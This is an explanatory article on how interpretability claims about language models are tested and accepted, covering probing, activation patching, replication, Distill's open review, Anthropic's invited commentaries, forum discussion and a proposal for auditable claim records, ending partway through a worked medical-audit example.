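# How public commentary and independent replication shape the acceptance of interpretability claims

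## What an interpretability claim is and how it gets checked

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions are good. Nobody writes down the rules the model uses to answer a question, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. An interpretability claim is a statement about what a network's internal parts represent or compute. For example, it might state that a model identifies a country before identifying its capital, rather than only that the model names the capital correctly.

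Researchers publish many such claims as preprints or web articles, and other people test them in forum threads, invited commentaries, blog posts and repeat experiments. A journal or conference later reviews some of this work, but not all of it. People disagree about whether this open checking deserves trust, partly because one sentence can contain several claims. The sentence about countries and capitals is an example, and a check can settle one of its claims without settling the others.

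### The basic methods

Suppose a language model reads "The capital of the country that makes champagne is" and continues with "Paris". A person would reason from champagne to France, then from France to Paris. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call France, the unstated middle item, the bridge entity.

The model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an update and adds it to the list. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, and a neuron is one activation at a fixed place in a layer. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, activations change with every prompt. The model uses the final list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Paris" scores highest.

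A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers think represents one concept. If this model has a France feature, its activations should lie further along that direction for the champagne prompt than for the same prompt about sake. A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers think carry out one behaviour together. For this prompt, it might consist of some parts that map "champagne" to France and others that map "France" and "capital" to Paris.

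A researcher can test whether the model's activations contain information about France by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. She collects activations from many prompts that imply different countries, labels them by country, trains the probe on most of them and tests it on the rest.

Activation patching goes further and interferes with the computation. The researcher runs the model once on the champagne prompt and once on the sake prompt, which yields "Tokyo". She then repeats the sake run, but overwrites the activation of one component, $k$, with the value from the champagne run. The usual score is

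$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{sake run with } k \text{ overwritten}) - F(\text{sake run}),$$

where $F$ could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". A large value suggests that $k$ contributes to the answer "Paris". The score depends on choices that look like details. As Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out, switching $F$ from logits to probabilities can reorder which components seem important, and a badly chosen second prompt can push the model into states it would not normally enter. Ablation is a blunter relative of patching: the researcher sets an activation to zero, or to its average, and looks for damage.

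Steering means adding a direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$ while the model runs: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. If adding a direction thought to represent Japan changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the direction has some causal effect on the answer.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and is trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few of them. After training, researchers look at the texts on which each feature is active and use their judgment to give it a name, such as "France".

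### The layers of a claim

"The model works out the country first" contains at least five statements.

| Layer | What it asserts about the champagne prompt |
|---|---|
| Measurement | A probe can read "France" off the activations of a middle layer. |
| Causal effect | Replacing the France pattern with a Japan pattern changes the answer to "Tokyo". |
| Explanation | The model looks up the country and then uses it to look up the capital. |
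| Generality | The same thing happens for other questions and in other models. |
| Practical use | Someone can use the pattern to correct the model's mistakes, or to monitor reasoning it does not write out. |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's causal ladder to the step from the top row to the next. The ladder separates association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence for a claim on one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The paper's worked example is refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention changes how often the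 model refuses, she may claim that effect for the conditions she tested. She may not yet say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold up against new attacks.

The gap appears in two-hop questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites mechanistic studies in which the model retrieves the bridge entity correctly, but its higher layers often fail to use it. A probe on such a model would correctly find France, but this would not show how the model produces its answer. For this reason, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) pairs its probes, one for each hop, with an intervention that changes the entity at only one hop. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) swapped the middle step inside three Claude models on 50 two-hop prompts and got the matching new answer in 54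 to 70 percent of trials, which is evidence for the second row of the table.

An intervention can have a real causal effect and still be explained wrongly. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave ten two-option questions about capitals to Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and selected 12 neurons by how much setting them to zero hurt the answer. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. These results would usually suggest that the neurons handle capitals, but the margin hardly moved when Yavuz gave them the values they take on other capital questions, because their activations were almost constant from question to question. Zeroing them had removed a steady signal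 that the model depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it had removed information about any particular capital.

In his second experiment, Yavuz chose the neurons differently and copied their activations from a question whose answer is the bridge entity into the two-hop question. For a chain running from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, a slightly larger Qwen model switched its answer from "Paris" to "France". Across three model families, the answer began with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 chains, and never did with random neurons. This is better evidence that the neurons carry content, but Yavuz notes that activations from an unrelated chain also did substantial damage, so part of the effect is disruption. The 12 neurons also weren't a single unit, because in 17 of the 28 chains where the whole group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip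 it alone, judged by the logits. These results come from a single-author preprint on small models and 20 handwritten chains. They show that a group of neurons can pass the standard causal checks even when its description is wrong, but not how often that happens.

The champagne answer could also have a simpler explanation. "Champagne" and "Paris" occur together in a great deal of text, so a model could have learned the pairing without using France as an intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, address this by removing test questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

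Papers seldom state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out their explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten deliberately chosen papers that use causal language and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. A further audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30, supported the same conclusion, but some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

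Testing whether a claim about a circuit generalizes requires deciding what counts as the same circuit in another model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which two circuits can correspond: function, position in the network, the point in training at which they emerge, relations to other parts, and geometry. Trott tested two of these on a simple component, the attention head that attends to the previous token (an attention head moves information between positions in the text). He used Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads emerged at about the same point in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied more. A claim that names "layer 14" may therefore fail in another model even if a less specific version holds.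 Trott's data also show only which tokens the heads attend to, which doesn't prove what the heads do.

Practical use is partly independent of everything above it. Joshi and colleagues mention a probe that detects a concept with high accuracy, even though steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. Conversely, a steering vector may work for years even if the theory of why it works is wrong.

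### Reproduction, replication and reinterpretation

A reproduction runs the original code or method on the same model and data to check whether it gives the same numbers. It tests the measurement, and it tests the causal effect to the extent that the effect is a number. It can expose a bug, a lucky random seed or a result copied wrongly into a table, but not a bad experimental design, because it repeats that design. Anyone who reran only the zeroing step of Yavuz's first experiment would get his 27 percent and could still form a false belief about capitals.

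In a replication, other people redo the experiment with their own implementation, often on another model. This tests the measurement or the effect again, and using another model also tests whether the result generalizes. How much a replication tests depends on which parts the replicators redo. In July 2026, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the reading method of Gurnee and colleagues to Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt was about "the animal that spins webs", and the word "spiders" appeared in the middle layers before "legs" did. This supports the measurement, but only on one prompt. The article's causal evidence for its spider example, a swap of spider for ant that changed the answer from 8 to 6, comes from the original work on Claude.

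A replication is also weaker evidence about the original result when it uses a different model. An essay by the company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In a follow-up, Yavuz got the same switch in three much smaller models with neurons he chose himself. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so his work does not confirm the original result, and he says he does not claim to refute it.

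Reinterpretation accepts the measured result but explains it differently. It is the only one of the three that directly challenges the explanation. It may need no new experiment, which makes it easy to offer, but if the rival explanation predicts the same numbers as the original, readers can't tell which is right. Testing them requires a case where their predictions differ. For example, the shortcut explanation of two-hop answers makes a different prediction for pairs that never appeared together in training. A null baseline can also help test an explanation, by applying the same method where there is nothing to find, such as in a network with random weights. If the method still reports findings there, its findings elsewhere need another justification. None of the three shows whether a finding is useful in practice, which requires a trial on a real task, preferably with a simpler tool for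 comparison.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Lan and colleagues call the exact rerun a "replication" and the varied one a "reproduction", so it helps to check what people ran before relying on the label.

### Two routes to a verdict

In formal review, authors submit a manuscript to a journal or conference. An editor or chair assigns reviewers, often three or four, who write reports, usually with scores. The authors reply in a rebuttal, sometimes with extra experiments, and the reviewers may revise their opinions. The editor or chair then accepts or rejects the manuscript. Reviewers mostly judge the manuscript as written and rarely rerun the experiments.

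In the open route, a team posts a preprint or web article, often with code and sometimes with a browser demonstration, and readers comment on it. Under the Alignment Forum version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about its 2025 work on circuits in Claude, one reader looked forward to seeing the method used in cases with more external validation, such as hard auditing games. Authors can also ask for criticism. Anthropic invited experts to comment and published the collection as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Some readers rerun the code or build their own version, and follow-up posts report the results. The authors may answer, revise their work or not respond. Critics don't need to be appointed, and nobody has to make a final decision about the claim.

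Many results take both routes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly on neurons, without an SAE. It appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it among that year's posters. It can be hard to tell afterwards which route led to a given correction in such a paper.

### How acceptance shows

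Acceptance here means observable reliance on a claim, which is easier to establish than what researchers privately believe. One sign of reliance is use in tools. Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting model internals, hosts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related dictionaries from Alibaba, Goodfire, academic groups and individual researchers, which shows that many people think they are worth making. The site also lists the release for a paper whose title says that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, so a listing is not an endorsement of any explanation.

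Later work that depends on a claim is stronger evidence, provided its results would fail if the claim were false. A change of research plans, such as dropping a method or moving people onto it, is also stronger evidence, because the team has to give something up. A reworded claim shows that criticism reached the authors and that they now stand behind a different version. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

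Citation counts don't separate papers that rely on a result from papers that cite it for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues, for example, cite four papers as examples of associational evidence described in stronger language, and each of the four gains a citation. Upvotes are even weaker evidence because they take only a click, tend to arrive before anyone has had time to run an experiment, and don't show whether the reader found the post correct, well written or merely interesting.

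People who agree on these distinctions still disagree about how far to trust open checking. Some think open discussion already serves as the field's peer review, because it is fast and attracts the people best able to find faults. Others think informal checking is useful but needs formal standards and a lasting record before anyone outside the field can rely on it. Still others think neither comments nor repeat runs can validate an explanation without controls that could have shown it to be wrong.

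## The view that open discussion is the field's working peer review

The editors of Distill, an online machine-learning journal for articles with interactive diagrams, made one of the fullest arguments for treating open discussion as peer review. They put the journal on hiatus in July 2021 and, in the statement announcing it, Distill (2021), recommended self-publication for most papers.

Part of the editors' argument is about speed. In journal review, authors have the most at stake but little control, while reviewers are overloaded and gain nothing by hurrying. An author who sends a draft to colleagues can follow up with them, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than decide whether to accept a paper. In the editors' experience, this informal feedback is often faster and more useful.

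They also wrote that a paper about COVID may need a gatekeeper because its errors could mislead the public, but that for each paper like that, thousands of others have an audience of "a handful of the same researchers we ask to perform review". Interpretability fits this description. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks part by part, and Anthropic's own team had 17 people. On this view, it makes little sense to delay a paper for the whole field while three of its members review it.

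The editors granted that journal review can keep out misinformation, save readers' time, give junior researchers feedback and, when reviewers don't know the authors' names, make judgments fairer. But they doubted that journals are the best way to get these benefits, and they were unsure how well reviewers catch errors. They gave no figures for this and relied mostly on their own experience as editors, which included an experiment with public review two years earlier.

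### Distill's experiments with open review

Distill had made its reviewing visible well before that experiment. An editorial on the journal's first year (Distill, 2018) described how each article had a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and how reviewers raised their points in the repository's issue tracker. Readers could follow the exchange, compare versions and propose corrections after publication. Some articles came with notebooks, pages of code that run in a browser, which let readers recompute a diagram and then change the experiment. More than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles.

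The larger experiment, in 2019, concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier gives the wrong label. Many researchers regarded them as symptoms of defects in the models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that do predict the label but that people can't make sense of and that small changes can flip. This is a claim about what a network uses to reach its answer, so it has the same layers as an interpretability claim.

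Their central test slightly alters each training photo until a trained classifier mistakes it for another class, then labels it as that class. Each class is always moved to the same wrong class, so every cat photo might be labelled "dog". To a person, all the labels are now wrong. Yet a new classifier trained on these images does well on ordinary, correctly labelled photos, so the alterations must contain patterns that are useful on real images.

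Three months later Distill published six invited comments with the authors' replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces and summarizes them. Chris Olah, an editor of the journal, ran the process. He and a colleague picked some commenters because they were already working on the results and others because they knew the subject. Some commenters spent weeks on the work. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both started out sceptical, each wrote their own implementation of the test and got the same result. No attempt at replication failed, and the original authors had helped by releasing their code, models and data.

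Goh also looked for another explanation. In a second version of the test, each image gets a random new label. Suppose a plainly visible feature $f$ equals $1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and the random label $y$ is also $1$ or $-1$. At first the two are unrelated, so the average of $f \cdot y$ is zero. Altering the image to suit its label pushes $f$ a small distance $\eta$ towards $y$, and the average becomes

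$$\mathbb{E}[(f + \eta y)\,y] = \eta > 0.$$

The new classifier could then be learning a visible feature that had leaked into the alterations. Goh showed that leakage accounts for a small part of the result in this version, but he found no evidence of it in the first. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why with a similar cat-and-dog example. When every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", $y = -f$, so the average is $-1 + \eta$ and the visible feature still points to the wrong answer.

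Nakkiran's comment changed how the authors stated their claim. He constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful about real images, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. In reply, the authors listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make, thanked Nakkiran for pointing out the likely misunderstanding, and promised to clarify this in the paper. They posted a new version six days after the discussion appeared, which fits the promise but doesn't prove that his comment prompted the revision. The new version kept the title, which is what most people will remember. The measurements stood, but the explanation narrowed to the claim that useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, and that fixing bugs will not remove it.

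*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through formal review at the conference NeurIPS. The meta-review on the NeurIPS page, which sums up the reviewers' opinions, is a short paragraph. In it, the meta-reviewer praises the paper, notes that all the reviewers agreed early on its merits and urges the authors to make the changes they had offered in their rebuttal. A summary can't show how carefully the reviewers read the paper. They also asked for additions, so the comments on Distill don't deserve all the credit for the final version. But a reader deciding how far to trust the result learns much more from Distill's record, which includes replications and replies to each objection.

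The editors concluded from this experiment that reviewers will put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper matters to the community and their review counts as a scientific contribution. That is plausible, but people around the world were already arguing about this paper before Distill invited anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much attention an ordinary paper would get. The process also needed an editor, and Distill's editors were volunteers who by 2018 could spend 20 to 80 hours on a single article. They were also mentoring authors whose work they might then have to reject. Several editors had burned out by 2021, which was one reason for the hiatus, separate from their views on publishing.

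### Comments under the Transformer Circuits papers

Olah went on to work at Anthropic, whose interpretability team began publishing on its own website in December 2021. According to the introduction to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but with Distill on hiatus, it followed the example of the researcher David Ha and built websites for its research. For two of its 2022 papers, the team also copied the discussion article, printing comments from invited researchers under the text. It used invited commentaries again in 2026 for its claim about a global workspace in Claude.

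The earlier of these papers, from March 2022, is about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, then at the next "Harry" the head looks back to "Potter" and makes the model more likely to predict it. The paper explored the hypothesis that such heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to what is in its prompt. The team invited researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment on it.

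Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads reliably appeared in his group's two-layer models. The group also tested how well the simple description of these heads fits by replacing a head's attention pattern with an idealized one and measuring how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. An exact "look one token back" rule kept 99 percent of the contribution of the supporting head, which attends to the previous token. A simple matching rule kept about 65 percent of the induction head's contribution, and adding a rule for longer matches raised that to about 75 percent, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

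The other commenter, Tom Lieberum, a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the paper's criterion to public GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He disagreed with the paper on a side question, how long a text must be before induction heads form. He had seen models learn induction easily from sequences of only four tokens, and he thought the required length depended more on the data than on the model. The paper thanked both men in its acknowledgments but included no reply to either.

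Both comments support the existence of induction heads, and Scherlis's adds causal evidence from small models. Both are headed "Replication", so a reader could easily miss that neither tested the larger hypothesis that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models.

The second paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, appeared in September 2022. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between the features. The paper studied this in very small networks trained on artificial data, which anyone can train with little compute, and it drew more comments than the first paper. Six of them report replications, from people at Redwood, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. According to the authors, the replicators wrote their own code from an early draft instead of running the notebook that came with the paper. A bug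 in the original code would therefore probably have shown up, and the authors told Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI that this gave them more confidence in results that had surprised them.

The comments that went beyond repetition were more informative. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the diagrams showing when superposition occurs look quite different with another activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside a network). Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly, in which two features share one dimension. The paper had described networks that store these features in opposite directions, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. McGrath found conditions in which the best solution stores both in the same direction and so confuses them. The authors replied that they hadn't realized this could happen without correlated features.

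Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained something the authors had only observed. They had measured how much of a dimension feature $i$ gets by

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the vector that represents the feature and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features that share a line in opposite directions score ½ each. The authors had noticed that the scores add up to the number of dimensions when the features pack efficiently. Zhang pointed out that for evenly spread vectors $D_i$ is roughly the leverage score, a standard quantity in matrix approximation, and leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix, which here is the number of dimensions.

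In another comment, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture reported that a sparse autoencoder recovered almost exactly the features they had planted in artificial data, but that their results on a small language model were inconclusive. A year later, Anthropic's team published its own work with sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model.

This is a good record, and few conference papers have six replications. But nobody in the section disputes the paper's main idea, and the invitations went to researchers who had already taken part in discussions of the preliminary results. One comment was signed by three people, one of whom co-wrote the original paper. The replications also establish only what happens in toy networks, and repeating those experiments could not show whether large language models store their features in the same way.

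### Remarks at a lab meeting

Since 2023 the thread has also carried collections of short notes. Anthropic's team asks readers in *Circuits Updates* (2024) to treat these as they would a colleague's preliminary remarks over a few minutes at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Some are early results from continuing projects, and others are points too minor for a paper.

The authors' confidence varies from note to note within an edition. In January 2024 they listed features from an eight-layer model, expressed "moderate" confidence in the labels, and compared the labels to a biologist's field notes. They also warned that the list was not a random sample because they had searched for safety-relevant features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) called *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* an informal note and wrote that they "preliminarily find" its results.

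The notes include findings that would be hard to publish as conference papers. In July 2024 Anthropic described an attempt to reproduce tables from the thread's first paper, which describe a one-layer model as a set of rules that predict the next token from the current token and an earlier one. The result depended on subtle details of training and was "quite fiddly to reproduce". In the best runs, 25 to 75 percent of the entries were interpretable rules. The team advised suspicion of results below about 10 percent, because the reader may be interpreting mirages. Anyone who wants to build on the first paper needs to know this.

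Corrections can also be fast. The January 2024 edition recommended "ghost grads" as significantly better than the team's previous method. Ghost grads are an extra training signal meant to revive dead features, the features of a sparse autoencoder that never activate. By April, Anthropic had stopped using them. With a new training setup, fewer than 1 percent of features were dead, and ghost grads brought no improvement. The January note now opens with a warning that the team's views have changed.

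Olah used the July edition to revise a definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which had called a representation linear if each feature corresponds to a direction. A paper by Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features made him see that this definition combined the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale like vectors. He now uses "linear" only for the second claim. A sceptic could call this a retreat, because the hypothesis that representations are linear survives the new evidence only under the new wording. But *Toy Models of Superposition* had already promised an appendix on multidimensional features in 2022, so its authors had not meant to rule them out, though they never published the appendix.

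There is little evidence on whether later readers keep to the lab-meeting norm. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study of how induction heads form, says only that they "may be critical" for in-context learning, which is as cautious as the original. But this is a single case, and the original was a full paper rather than an update. The norm is probably weakest where an update gives instructions. The April 2024 edition lists default settings for training sparse autoencoders and cautions that its authors hadn't tested every choice, but that caveat is lost when someone copies the learning rate into a script. Someone who adopted ghost grads in January would have had to return to the site to learn that the advice had changed.

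### What the forums add

LessWrong is a public forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is its sister site for technical work on AI alignment. Commenters on both sites discuss questions too narrow for a paper. In an exchange from *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Arora responds to a post on confusions about induction heads. He writes that one of its points makes the heads seem a much less coherent category, and he asks whether some of them might stay inactive on random sequences because such sequences look nothing like the training data. Alexandre Variengien, who wrote the post, replies that he isn't sure and offers related evidence that his group had not yet published. The exchange did not settle the question, which matters to anyone who counts induction heads by testing them on random sequences.

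The forums also re-evaluate old posts. The Alignment Forum's *LessWrong Review* page describes an annual review as "kind of like our site's peer review process". It covers posts from the year before, so that hype has had time to fade and flaws to surface. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. That vote is quadratic, so each further vote for the same post uses more of a voter's allowance than the last. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether later work or criticism has invalidated the post. The announcement of *The LessWrong 2022 Review* presents the process as a correction to the site's everyday fads and pursuit of karma (points from upvotes).

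Conferences rarely revisit a paper after accepting it, so this review fills a gap. But voters judge which posts were most valuable, a valuable post can still be wrong, and reviewers don't have to rerun anything. The organizers seem to have recognized these limits for technical work, since two of them wrote a post asking for help working out what "a proper AI Alignment review" would look like.

### Lost comments, shared assumptions and missing replies

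Critics of the practice point out that comments get lost. Few of the people who read a paper in its first week see a correction that arrives a year later. Anthropic acknowledged in January 2024 that late comments "might not be seen" and began to list recent ones in a digest. Distill's public version histories and the forums' annual review address the same problem, but they help only readers who go back to the site or the repository, not those who know the claim from a citation or a talk.

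Another worry is that people who read the same forums share assumptions and may all miss the same mistake. Distill acknowledged in 2018 that it often had to bring in outside editors because of social ties within its small community. The editors' later remark about the handful of readers offers one reply, since a journal would have to draw its reviewers from the same group, but this only shows that journals share the problem. A better reply is that two of the 2019 replicators began as sceptics and accepted what their experiments showed, and that one of them still found a case the original paper's wording had not allowed for.

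Authors also don't have to answer comments. A conference can make a decision depend on the authors' rebuttal, but researchers who publish a web article can ignore a criticism indefinitely. Defenders reply that researchers care what their peers think, and that a well-run discussion gives everyone a chance to respond before the final version appears. In the 2019 discussion, the authors answered all six comments and ran new experiments for some of them. But that discussion had an editor who collected the comments and made sure the replies came in. Without an editor, a reply depends on the authors' time and interest, and even friendly comments, like the two on induction heads, can go unanswered.

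## The view that informal checking needs formal standards and a lasting record

Researchers who want more structure mostly like open discussion and think the field has learned a lot from it, but they also worry about lost comments and missing replies. They complain that newcomers and outsiders can't find the lessons, and that checking claims doesn't help a researcher's career.

### Where the lessons end up

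*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan and colleagues, makes the fullest case for structure and takes an example from LessWrong. A well-known paper had described a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A commenter retested this circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original effect, and the commenter wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues suspect that somebody has since answered the question, but the paper's readers won't know about the comment, and anyone who does find it has to search for the answer.

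Forum comments are at least public. Replies on Discord, a chat service that interpretability researchers also use, get lost among other messages, and private correspondence reaches only the people in it.

The problem extends beyond interpretability. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a machine-learning paper with nearly 14,000 citations whose second author has said publicly that its results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments on several websites. In another example, a researcher noticed that a new training algorithm had beaten its rival only because the rival was badly tuned. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it.

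Public warnings are hard to use when they don't name the paper. In *zroe1's Shortform* on LessWrong, zroe1 wrote that a safety paper with over 100 karma was "mostly false" and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup. Readers asked which paper it was, but zroe1 declined to name it, so they didn't know which paper to stop relying on and its authors couldn't defend themselves. One researcher replied that a failed check can also mean that a sound result depends on details the authors never wrote down, and worried that people would confuse such papers with misleading ones. A record of what the checker ran, with the authors' reply attached, would help readers tell the two apart.

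Outsiders are in a worse position than forum readers. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that organizations using certain AI systems be able to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A hospital that wanted to use an interpretability result to meet this requirement would have to judge the result without knowing what insiders know. Formal review might not show whether the result is reliable either. Lan and colleagues open with two reviewed papers that made contradictory claims about the same mechanism, and a third paper later found both partly right.

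### The academic complaint about forum research

Academics had complained about forum-based research for years before this proposal. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to a "critical divide" between two communities. The older one came from natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle language, and the newer one called its own work mechanistic interpretability. They found four uses of the word. The strictest technical use requires a causal claim, while a looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the word for a cultural movement or for interpretability as a whole. A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title therefore can't tell whether to expect causal evidence.

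According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), NLP researchers at first accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already adopted and refined. The newcomers answered that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Both sides could be right, but the complaint is a problem for anyone who treats forum discussion as peer review, because commenters can point out that a method is old or has a known flaw only if they have read the older work.

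Stephen Casper made a related criticism on the Alignment Forum itself, in his 2023 series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. Lan and colleagues cite it for its argument that the field needs the rigor of engineering and its warning about cherry-picking, where researchers show results only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples.

The two communities have since moved closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, independent groups such as Apollo Research, and universities including Harvard and MIT. Casper is one of them. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews. Wiegreffe co-authored MIB, a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on shared tasks and keeps some of its test data private. Accounts still differ on how far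 the reconciliation goes. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that the NLP community had come to embrace the broad cultural use of "mechanistic", but a year later *Unboxing the Black Box* described the term as not widely adopted in academia. Joint papers also don't prove that newcomers now read the older literature.

### A record that people keep revising

One of the three parts of Lan and colleagues' proposal is what they call continuous reviewing. Researchers could use a shared platform to post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, an extra ablation or a question about a single plot. Each result would have a repository with its code and evidence, so that others could continue the work. Users could build a public portfolio of reviews and partial contributions, much as programmers do on GitHub. Lan and colleagues see the platform partly as an extension of LessWrong, and they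 want it to complement peer review, not replace it.

Guidelines would grow out of this material. A user might propose that anyone who claims to have found a circuit should run a particular test. Others would add experiments for and against the rule to its page, and professional auditors could consult the page when choosing their own standards. The rules would be minimal and open to revision. One example in the paper is that a researcher who interprets an SAE's features should train the SAE several times with different random seeds, because the features can vary with the seed.

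The remaining part is a way to trace what a claim depends on. Each claim would link to the specific plot, experiment or assumption that supports it, rather than to a whole paper as an ordinary citation does, and each of those would link to its own support. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people who follow them. Lan and colleagues also suggest giving each claim a score between 0 and 1, computed from weighted logical rules. Language models would extract the evidence from papers, and people would check it.

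They describe these scores as suggestions and expect researchers to draw different graphs for the same claim, because people disagree about what the claim depends on. This expectation is realistic, but it means two experts could give a claim different scores. An outsider would then have to decide which expert to trust, which is the problem the platform was meant to solve.

### One claim through the scheme

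Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented medical case. A model reads short patient descriptions and labels those with signs of a heart attack as urgent. Researchers use activation patching and conclude that certain components do the reasoning behind this label. The claim is useful because when clinical guidelines change, developers could adjust only those components instead of retraining the whole model.

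The auditors define the behaviour precisely and fix the model version, code, random seeds and test data. They read a sample of the prompts and of the altered versions, in which other realistic details replace key symptoms. The altered prompts are still fluent, but the model labels fewer of them correctly, so there is a drop in accuracy for patching to reverse. The auditors then repeat the search for the components and find the effects where the paper reports them. They record the normal, altered and patched runs, and reproduce the main plots with new seeds and held-out prompts. The effects are of similar size, so on these checks alone the reproduction would count as successful.

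But the study had measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors recompute the results with the logit difference

$$\Delta \ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}),$$

where $z$ is a label's logit. By this measure, several of the components have a negligible effect or even a negative one.

Suppose, for example, that on an altered prompt the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20 percent, "non-urgent" 30 percent and all other words together 50 percent. Patching a component cuts the other words to 10 percent and raises the two labels to 36 and 54 percent. The probability of "urgent" has almost doubled, but its ratio to the probability of "non-urgent" is the same. The logit difference is the logarithm of that ratio, so it stays at $\ln(20/30) = \ln(36/54) \approx -0.41$.

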